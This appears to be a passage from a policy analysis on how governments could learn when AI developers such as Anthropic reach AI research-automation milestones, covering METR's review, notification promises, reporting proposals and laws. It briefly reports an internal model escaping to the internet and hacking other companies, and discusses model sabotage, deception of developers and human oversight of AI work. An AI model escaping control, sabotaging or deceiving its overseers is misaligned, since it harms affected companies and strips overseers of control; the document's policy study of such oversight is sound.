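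METR also reviewed the August risk report, and could compare the public version with a private one. Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

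METR and Anthropic largely agreed on the substance, including that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by then, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in all of these estimates. The two organisations disagreed mainly about how to describe a near miss to people who could not see the numbers, and Anthropic chose the more reassuring description.

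Zvi quotes METR as saying that it gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic's redactions removed analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress and forecasts of how future models will perform. Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected from future models, so an outsider would need these forecasts to check the decision.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a dispute that the redactions have made hard to resolve. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the benchmark scores public. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take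 the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced, which counts in METR's favour. But Ord cannot weigh the redacted evidence, and neither could a regulator who had only the public report.

The terms of METR's work have varied from one project to the next, and a government could not build a warning system on terms that each company negotiates afresh. When METR reviewed another part of the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR did not change its conclusions, but the review relied solely on the company's internal report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers and stated that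 they had removed nothing important apart from what it noted in the text.

METR has still disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its finding on the risk from automated research. It thought that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that the company had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic declared such an acceleration six months later.

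### How the burden of proof changes the answer

The same evidence can mean that a company has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, depending on who has to prove what. Suppose the threshold is a doubled pace, and take METR's benchmark estimate as the evidence:

| Rule | Test | METR's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed unless ruled out | Top of the 95% interval is at least 2 | 2.8 | Crossed |
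| More likely than not | Central estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | Not crossed, narrowly |
| Not crossed until shown | Bottom of the 95% interval is at least 2 | 1.5 | Not crossed |

The interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 times the central estimate. If those proportions held, the strictest rule would trigger a warning once the central estimate reached about 1.4, and the most lenient once it reached about 2.5. A company whose pace rose by 0.1 of the old rate each month would take almost a year to go from 1.4 to 2.5. Even Ord's lower figure of 1.4 would be just enough to trigger a warning under the strictest rule. The choice of rule can therefore affect the timing of a warning more than the technical disputes about the estimate do.

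Anthropic has applied the strictest rule to another danger. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections against helping to make weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not determined that it did. The company's definition for research automation uses two standards of proof. Automation need only be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, but even faster progress must seem likely to follow. Reviewers who agree on every number could therefore still disagree about whether to expect faster progress.

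The burden of proof also affects what a company chooses to measure. If a regulator has to show that a company has crossed the threshold, the company gains by keeping poor records, since the trigger won't fire on weak evidence. Requiring the company to show that it has not crossed the threshold gives it an incentive to measure carefully and let outsiders check. This is a strong reason to put the burden on developers, which hold nearly all the evidence.

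A developer might never be able to satisfy the "crossed unless ruled out" rule. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the capabilities of public models relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. As tests become less informative, the range of plausible estimates widens and its upper end rises, even if nothing has changed inside the company. The rule could then keep every frontier developer above the threshold permanently. Officials would learn to ignore the warning, and a company that had shown restraint would gain nothing by it. The rule is much easier to defend when it triggers only an inspection or a request for data, because that response also reduces the uncertainty.

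### Five possible deciders

A government could let the developer certify that a milestone has been reached, or give that job to someone else. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each candidate would do it.

| Decider | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Highest | Lowest | Days, if it wants to decide | To investors, and to regulators where the law provides |
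| Embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's | High | Moderate, since the company can limit access | Days or weeks once in place | Mainly to its reputation |
| Accredited auditor | Whatever the law or contract requires | Strong on checking records, scarcer on AI research | Moderate if the company chooses and pays | Weeks or months | Lawsuits and loss of accreditation |
| Government institute | Voluntary unless a law compels it | Depends on hiring | High from companies, lower from politicians | Weeks or months | To ministers, legislators and courts |
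| Expert committee advising a minister | Only what others provide | Broad | High if members have no stake in the result | Days, if the evidence is ready | The minister answers for the decision |

The developer's advantage in speed is smaller than it looks. Anthropic had all of its own data, yet if the July models had already met the threshold, its declaration came almost four months late. A company moving at twice the old pace would make almost eight months' worth of progress in that time. The people in charge of the decision are also not independent of the business. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, is one of seven co-founders who, under the structure that Observer describes, would together control 50.1% of shareholder votes.

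Liability could make a developer's own statements more reliable. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company that reported 1.97 as "less than 2" would have a good case for that exemption. A law that required the company to publish its central estimate and range would leave it less room to choose favorable wording.

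Embedding evaluators inside AI companies would solve the problem of evaluators arriving late. Anthropic promised in September to host outside assessors with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to match it. Zvi notes in his reading of the prospectus that this is the only part of Anthropic's plan to slow frontier AI development that it will carry out without the rest of the industry. McCandlish described the METR assessment as separate from that promise but a good illustration of its value. A METR researcher had also spent weeks working inside Anthropic before METR (2026) published its June progress report.

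Long stays matter because an evaluator's first impressions can be wrong. METR's understanding of Anthropic's bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks as it received more detailed information. An evaluator who stayed all year would also see new models as they finished training, instead of reconstructing events afterwards.

The weakness of embedded evaluators is that they depend on the company they assess. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it uses access and free tokens from the companies it assesses. A company that disliked a finding could offer less access next time, and evaluators who work beside its staff every day may come to share their assumptions. For a government trigger, the essential protection would be a right to report directly to a public authority without the company's permission, because evaluators could otherwise see that a milestone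 had been reached and be unable to tell anyone who could act.

An auditor is further from the company's daily work but can have firmer duties. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards. They propose four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that would hold even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. METR's work at Anthropic was deep but not continuous, and it ended on 29 October, twelve days before the company announced that it had met the threshold.

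Auditors would be most useful for checking whether the data are complete. They could confirm that a company had included every model, that nobody had altered the logs and that this year's benchmarks matched last year's. They would find it harder to certify a forecast about future models, because there is no accepted standard for judging whether one is right. They could at least check that the company actually believed its forecast and had used the same method when the answer was less convenient. As signed in 2025, SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to hire an auditor. If companies could choose and pay their own auditors, they could to some extent shop for a lenient one, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

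An expert committee can separate the scientific question from the political one. The World Health Organization does this for health emergencies, where a committee advises and the director-general decides. An AI committee could tell a minister that there was, for example, a 40% chance that a company's pace had doubled. The minister would then decide whether 40% was enough and would have to defend that choice in public. How much certainty is required would then be an open political decision, rather than depending on the habits of whoever wrote the assessment.

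Such a committee would still depend on others for its evidence. Many of the people who understand current AI research best work for developers or hold shares in them. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude much of this expertise, but loose rules would undermine trust in the result. People at METR disagreed even though they had all seen the same data, which suggests that a committee would often split. It should report the spread of its members' estimates, because a forced consensus would hide the chance of a doubling, which is what the minister most needs to know.

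For early warnings, the most promising arrangement is probably an embedded evaluator who reports to a government institute, which then makes the decision. This would combine the evaluator's access with the institute's public authority, since neither has both. A committee would be worth the extra time before a more drastic step. An auditor could check the records they all rely on.

### Whether the US government could decide for itself

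In the United States, the obvious institute is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its independence is already in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff had been officially asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting there could help a warning reach the president quickly, but it could also expose the staff to pressure over their findings. The Indian Express notes that President Trump disagreed with Anthropic's call for a slowdown, and a finding that AI research had doubled in speed would strengthen the case for one.

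The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework had still not been published. There is good reason to keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to answer them, but much less reason to hide who conducts the tests, what counts as a pass and who is told about a failure. If those rules stay secret, Congress and the public cannot tell, when officials say a milestone has not been reached, whether anyone tested for it.

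The administration has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves. The voluntary White House accord of September continued this approach, with promises of internal controls and outside auditors. Under this approach, a government institute sees only what companies choose to show it. That is a serious limitation in judging research automation, because the acceleration that METR found depended partly on three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

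If two and a half people can assess one company, fifteen could monitor six companies all year. Even several times that number, to handle security, legal work and disputes, would be a small team for a government. Hiring the right people would be harder, because they would need to understand frontier research well enough to question the researchers, and the companies being monitored would also want to hire them. METR, which already works with the UK's AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office, could help.

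Access is the larger problem, and Congress could address part of it without creating a new agency. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. A subpoena would reveal what the company knew in October, but a warning system needs such reports regularly, including from companies that never invited METR to assess them. A law could require every developer to give the government an unredacted copy whenever an outside assessor completes a report. Anthropic's worry about helping other developers go faster is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a government office that could keep it secret.

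## What developers have promised to tell governments

Until a law requires developers to report milestones, what a government learns about them depends largely on what developers have promised to tell it. Developers have made such promises since 2023, some at a government's request and some in their own safety policies. Anthropic's policy included one of the plainest, a sentence saying the company would notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections. Anthropic removed that sentence in February 2026.

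### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, these included security testing, technology for detecting AI-generated content and progress towards sharing information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) quotes a further commitment to "reporting their AI systems' capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use". Some developers separately promised the UK government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research.

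A company that reported its systems' capabilities honestly would have to disclose if one of them could do AI research. But the commitments contained no explicit rules, so each company could decide how much detail to give and when. Early access lets officials test a model's research skills, but it doesn't show them how much of the company's research the model does.

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Only some, including Inflection AI, explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which does not mean they abandoned the commitments. Some companies may have been doing the promised work for their own reasons anyway. But the administration that had asked for the promises was about to leave office, and the next one had little reason to check on them.

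The legal duty to report to the government did not last either. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to give the federal government information about training their largest models, along with the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, 2026), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed (Fortune, 2026). Because the review is tied to release, it might never cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

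The Seoul commitments of May 2024 added thresholds, which give a company a definite event to report. But each company wrote its own safety framework, setting its own thresholds and describing what would follow from reaching them. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger promises were feasible.

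The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for early warning than their scores. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. An official could not use such a framework to predict what a company would do when it reached a threshold, or to show afterwards that it had broken a commitment. The study assessed only what companies wrote, so a company with a vague framework might still behave well.

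### Anthropic's promise and its removal

In the version of its policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more protection than the ASL-2 Standard, the company's default under its system of AI Safety Levels. The next level, ASL-3, added stronger defences against theft and misuse.

Anthropic promised to apply ASL-3 protections to a model unless it could show that the model was well short of certain thresholds. These included significantly helping people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction, and fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

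In one footnote, Anthropic also said it would "likely" share a model's test results with a US government body, instead of publishing them, if it kept training the model or used it in a limited way without releasing it publicly. Outsiders would otherwise know least in this situation. In another footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its own protections if a rival passed a threshold without comparable ones, but would then press the US government to regulate.

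When Anthropic promised to give notice, it did not name an agency or set a deadline. It aimed to finish testing a notably more capable model and reach a decision within about a month, but it could give notice at any time after that.

The promise also had a less obvious flaw, which was that notice depended only on whether a model needed protections above ASL-2. Once Claude Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections because of the risk from weapons, any later model that was at least as capable would need them too, whatever its research skills. Officials could have received a notice about every new model without learning that one of them could replace a researcher, so research automation needs a separate notice.

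On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to notify the government. The policy's changelog describes the new version only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation, so someone who read only the changelog would not learn that the promise was gone. Anthropic's summaries of its April and May revisions do not mention restoring it.

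Anthropic put more weight on publication instead. Besides covering internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research in its regular risk reports, it promised to publish a discussion of any such model, or any other that posed significant extra risks, within 30 days of identifying it. In some ways this is a better early warning than the old promise, because it has a deadline, covers research automation directly and reaches every government at once. But the 30 days start only when the company decides that a model qualifies, which could be long after the model is first used.

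Version 3.0 no longer includes a confidential route to officials. Anthropic can redact its public reports to protect trade secrets, public safety, privacy or its legal position, and the redacted passages may be the ones a government most needs. If a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete copy. The reviewer may publish concerns but not confidential details. Version 3.0 does not require the company to send that copy to any government, so officials could learn that a reviewer was worried without seeing the evidence.

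In the new version, Anthropic did promise to send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to new kinds of chemical or biological weapons if AI could help produce them. The recommendations would be useful, but this promise does not commit Anthropic to telling policymakers when research automation reaches a milestone.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft was not among the signatories. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four steps that each company agreed to take:

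- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator check them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

In all four steps, the information stays with the company and its auditor. The controls are to cover "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord does not mention the automation of AI research, though a company could choose to include it.

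Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Critics told AP that the accord's language was vague and that it relied too much on self-policing. Companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. But seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors, so the accord could fill a gap. Auditors would also collect some of the evidence needed for a useful notice to the government.

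CNA (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. None of the reported items requires a company to tell the government anything.

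A company could still warn officials informally in a meeting like this. The officials and companies also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography, and repeated the government's assessment that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", so they do talk about particular capabilities. A private conversation can be faster than a formal notice, but the public and Congress cannot tell whether a company raised research automation or what officials did about it.

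The table compares the accord with the two versions of Anthropic's policy.

| Question | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a government recipient? | Yes, an unnamed "relevant" US body | No. Reports go to the public, the board and sometimes outside reviewers | No. Reports go to a committee of the company's board |
| What sets off a notice? | A model needs more than the default protections | No government notice. A risky internal model sets off a public update | Nothing |
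| Does it cover automation of AI research? | Yes, but the notice need not distinguish it from weapons risk | Yes, in the public reports | Not by name |
| Is there a deadline? | No | 30 days for the public update | Only for setting up controls and reviews |
| How firm is the wording? | "Will notify" | "Will publish" | Firm on controls, but "will aim to" on the first board review |

### Why a company might keep its promise

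A company that warned the government early could later show a court or its investors that it had not hidden the danger. California's SB 53 adds a more direct incentive. As Stelling and colleagues explain, the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework. Anthropic raised about 80,000 times that much in its stock-market listing, so the embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine.

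The same law could also discourage clear promises, since a company can hardly violate a statement about what it "may" do. It is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. Companies can also keep their ambitious promises separate from their legal ones. Anthropic, for example, addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework outside its main safety policy. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the threat of a fine for breaking the framework would do little to make Anthropic disclose how it uses AI in its own research.

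Reputation is another incentive, particularly when it affects hiring or relations with regulators, but it works best for promises that outsiders can check. The public would notice a missing risk report but probably not a missing confidential notice. A company could make its promise easier to check by publishing the date of each notice but not its contents.

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from others. Companies would then have a reason to report, because doing so would let them learn about dangers their rivals had found. Commercially sensitive details about training would go only to governments.

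Finally, a company that talks to the government early has a better chance of influencing the rules. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. It would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. It would also override some state laws on incident reporting. The federal government could block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that there was a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a doubling in the pace of AI research would not be enough by itself.

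A company that writes the first draft can thus offer the government more information while limiting how officials can use it. But companies do not always push for weaker rules. Mathur reports that Amodei, in his November essay, also asked for regulators to be able to block internal training and deployment. That power would go well beyond those in the draft bill.

### Why promises lapse, and the case for discretion

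A developer can change its policy whenever it likes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but governments have no say. In the May 2025 version of its policy, the company promised to publish any changes before they took effect. Version 3.0 lets it publish them on the day they take effect, so a government that had planned around a promised notice could lose that notice without warning. Other companies have also revised their promises, and Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear justification.

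Anthropic's main argument for the 2026 rewrite was that if one developer paused to add protections while its competitors carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument against a promise to pause unilaterally, but a much weaker one against a promise to notify, because sending a notice does not itself slow a company down. Notifying could still put a company at a disadvantage if it led to inspections or restrictions that rivals avoided by not reporting. That problem would largely disappear if every developer had to notify.

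Developers also want discretion because the technology changes quickly. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024 and said in 2026 that its lists of required controls had also proved too rigid. Its trouble ruling out that a model had reached the entry-level researcher threshold suggests that the problem was real. But a promise to notify can allow for such uncertainty. The 2025 version of Anthropic's promise applied whenever the company could no longer show that a model was safely below a threshold, whatever tests it used.

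Secrecy is the best reason to limit what a notice contains. A full notice might reveal commercial secrets and weaknesses in a model that attackers could use. Kolt and colleagues write that a government body receiving such information needs strong security, technical expertise, independence and the authority to act, and that governments still have to develop this combination. A developer could reasonably hesitate to send its most sensitive research to an office that might leak it. That risk justifies choosing the office carefully and keeping the first notice short, but it doesn't justify sending nothing. Saying that a company has reached a threshold reveals little about how it got there, and Anthropic publicly disclosed that it had reached one in its November prospectus.

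## How a notification system would work

Besides a company's promise to send notices, a notification system needs rules for who reads each notice and what that person must do next. Four proposals include some of these rules.

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues borrow from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw report it privately so that engineers can fix it before attackers learn of it. After interviewing 66 experts, they propose a clearinghouse inside the US government. "Finders", such as developers, outside testers and employees, would send it evidence of dangerous AI capabilities. Its staff would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger. Kolt and colleagues focus on which information should go to governments, rival developers and independent experts.

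Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has designed a scheme specifically for research automation. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) adapts the rules for US public companies, which file a report every quarter and an extra one when something important happens in between. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, focuses more on the body that receives the reports, which it wants to be a well-funded government centre with a direct line to senior officials.

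### What sets off a notice

In O'Brien and colleagues' system, a finder files a report when they see evidence of a "dual-use" capability, one that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Their examples include help with weapons, cyberattacks and "model autonomy", which covers long-term planning and a model's ability to copy itself. They do not list AI research as a separate category. A model that greatly speeds up AI research under close supervision might show none of the listed dangers, so its developer could honestly conclude that there was nothing to report.

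Kolt and colleagues leave open whether a date or a capability threshold should trigger a report. A date, such as a month before release, is easy to check but misses models that a company never releases. A threshold can cover those models but is harder to define.

ARI's scheme would require developers to file a report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in research automation. It would cover companies that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

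ARI does not define a "material" change, and it leaves the measurement rules to the regulator. Suppose the share of research computing that AI systems direct on their own rises from 20% to 30% in three weeks. One company might report the rise, while another might attribute it to a single large project and not report it. A fixed threshold, such as any rise of ten percentage points or more, would prevent this disagreement. The four-day deadline starts when a company discovers the change, so a company could delay its notice by measuring rarely, though the quarterly filing limits that delay.

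### What a notice should contain

O'Brien and colleagues would have each report identify the model and its developer, give the full results of tests for dangerous capabilities, describe current and planned protections, and state how much computing power went into training. They would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because thieves could use these to build a competing system. Kolt and colleagues would send much of this material to governments, including the design of planned training runs.

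A company's first notice about automation can be short. The omitted details matter more when an official asks whether the acceleration will continue, because the answer depends on which bottlenecks remain. Starting with a short notice and giving officials the right to demand more detail would limit how many secrets leave the company.

ARI is the only one of the four to specify a mandatory filing for research automation. Its main measure is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work, broken down by type of research activity. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of human work the AI replaced, would only supplement it. The difference matters because such estimates are already changing fast and depend on someone's judgment of how long a person would have taken. Inc. Russia, citing a letter that Britain's AI Security Institute sent to the prime minister on 30 November,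 reports that the average OpenAI researcher directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work each day. That is roughly twelve times the figure at the start of the year, which was about half a day's work.

Computing logs are relatively easy to audit, but they can be a misleading measure of how much an AI system influences research. A system that chooses which experiments to run may use little computing power and still have more influence than one that runs thousands of routine tests.

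In each ARI filing, the company would also have to show whether people can and do intervene before others use the AI's work, whether they have the time and information to check it, and what share of the AI's output they examine. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 changes a day to a company's training code and staff examine 50 of them, or 5%. If the systems start making 5,000 changes a day and staff still examine 50, the share falls to 1% without anyone deciding to weaken oversight. A falling share could give a warning even if the pace of research had not changed. Tracking the share would also help officials check a limit Anthropic has acknowledged. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight.

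O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a reporting system should also consider the projected capabilities of models that developers plan to train. Anthropic's November declaration, for example, relied on expected models, so Anthropic could not have reported it on a form limited to measurements.

Taken together, the proposals and the disputes over Anthropic's figures suggest a short form for an automation notice:

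- the milestone, the date, and whether the company has measured it or expects it;
- the models involved, including unreleased ones;
- the central estimate, its range and the baseline;
- the share of research computing that AI directs, and the share of AI work that people check;
- the protections in place and any that the company plans to add;
- a named person who can answer questions the same day.

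### Who receives it and what happens next

O'Brien and colleagues list several offices that could host the clearinghouse, including the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, its AI testing centre, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and an office in the Energy Department. They estimate that 15 staff with a budget of $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of which would at first come from five to ten companies. The staff would sort reports using a scheme like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which has categories such as "track", "attend" and "act".

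In one example, a model can attack critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse sends the developer's report to CISA, which repeats the test, finds the result alarming and tells the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Meanwhile, the developer strengthens its security. Later, agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses before an adversary can exploit them.

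The right agency to receive a notice about research automation is less obvious. Health officials could lead on biological weapons and the Energy Department on nuclear ones, but O'Brien and colleagues found no agency with clear responsibility for model autonomy. A team inside the clearinghouse would lead until the government found a more suitable body, so the clearinghouse would have to organise the response as well as sort the notices.

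O'Brien and colleagues would alert the president and the National Security Council to very large risks, such as threats of hundreds of deaths. This leaves a gap, because a doubling in the pace of AI research does not in itself involve a number of deaths. Automation would need its own rule, such as reporting any confirmed doubling to a named senior official, regardless of how much harm officials expect from it.

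IFP proposes giving the Commerce Department's testing centre, which it calls by its earlier name, CAISI, at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. This funding is about ten times the clearinghouse's budget, but the centre would also test models, advise other agencies and place staff inside AI companies. IFP has previously called for it to have a staff of 184. The centre would write guidelines in advance, including risk thresholds. If a threshold were crossed, officials would consider moving researchers and computing power from automated research to safety work and other uses.

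Under ARI's scheme, the regulator could examine a developer after a worrying filing or send an accredited outside verifier to inspect its records. The findings could lead to stricter reporting for that company and help set the next round of safety standards. ARI also proposes a court process for emergencies.

None of the four proposals gives officials a deadline for responding to an automation notice. Under ARI's proposal, a developer has four business days to file, but the regulator could leave the filing unread for a month. A law could require the recipient to acknowledge a notice within a day, decide within three days whether to investigate, and brief a named official within a week. It could also require written reasons for taking no action. These limits are illustrative, but they would add little work and would show afterwards where a warning had stalled.

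### What the law already requires

The main laws in California, New York and the European Union would not require a developer to notify the government just because it had reached a research-automation milestone, if nobody was harmed.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Would the milestone alone require a notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: incidents | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
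| California's SB 53: internal use | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | No, though a summary might mention it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Models that reach a computing threshold, and serious incidents | Two weeks for the threshold; "without undue delay" for incidents | No |
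| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Risk reports on models, and serious incidents | Around a model's release in the EU; 2 to 15 days for incidents, depending on the harm | No, though a risk report might cover it |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. AI could take over most of a company's research without causing any of these incidents.

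The summaries about internal use come closer, because they cover models that a company has not released. But they address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A company that considered its faster research safe would have no clear duty to mention the speed-up.

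IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research, and that neither would have made OpenAI disclose this summer's incident, in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. A lawyer might argue that SB 53's deception clause applied to that incident, but quietly reaching a milestone in automated research is much further from the laws' definitions than a break-in is.

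The EU's two-week notice depends on how much computing power goes into training a model, so officials may learn about a large model early without learning whether people or AI did the research behind it. The Code of Practice asks companies to consider a model's ability to automate AI research when they assess its risks. That could give the EU's AI Office useful evidence, but a company may never have to report on a model it keeps in-house.

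Two bills in Congress would go further on internal models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closest to requiring notice of a milestone, because it would cover an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The phrase "when unprompted" could exclude the most likely case, in which a company's staff tell the model to do the research. Deleting the phrase would make the bill far more useful as an early warning.

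The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A planned British law would require reports of serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, but it covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. The AI Security Institute plans to draft voluntary standards that include transparency about automated research.

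### One notice or regular reports

A one-off notice takes little effort to send and is hard to overlook. However, the company must recognise the milestone in time, and Anthropic has admitted that it has missed such an acceleration before.

Regular reports let officials see that a company is approaching the milestone. Suppose a law sets the milestone at AI leading 50% of a company's research, and the share doubles every quarter, from 6% to 12%, 25% and then 50%. A one-off notice would arrive only at 50%. With quarterly reports, officials would see at 25% that the next doubling would reach the milestone, and would have almost three months to prepare if the company files promptly. With annual reports, the share could go from 3% to 50% between reports.

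Several of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said that a system that responds only to sudden jumps can miss a danger that builds up through small improvements. They favoured being ready for closer, continuous monitoring, though they disagreed about how soon governments would need it.

Quarterly reports from six developers would total only 24 a year, far below the clearinghouse's expected load, so they probably wouldn't overwhelm officials with paperwork, which is the usual objection. The bigger danger is that staff who have read five uneventful reports may skim the sixth. Quarterly reports also become less timely as research speeds up. If the pace doubled, each report would cover what used to be six months of progress, so it would be sensible to require monthly reports from a company once it came near a milestone.

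Regular reports and urgent notices work best together. The regular reports give officials a baseline for judging an urgent notice, and the urgent notices cover sudden changes between reports.

### Secrecy, leaks and whistleblowers

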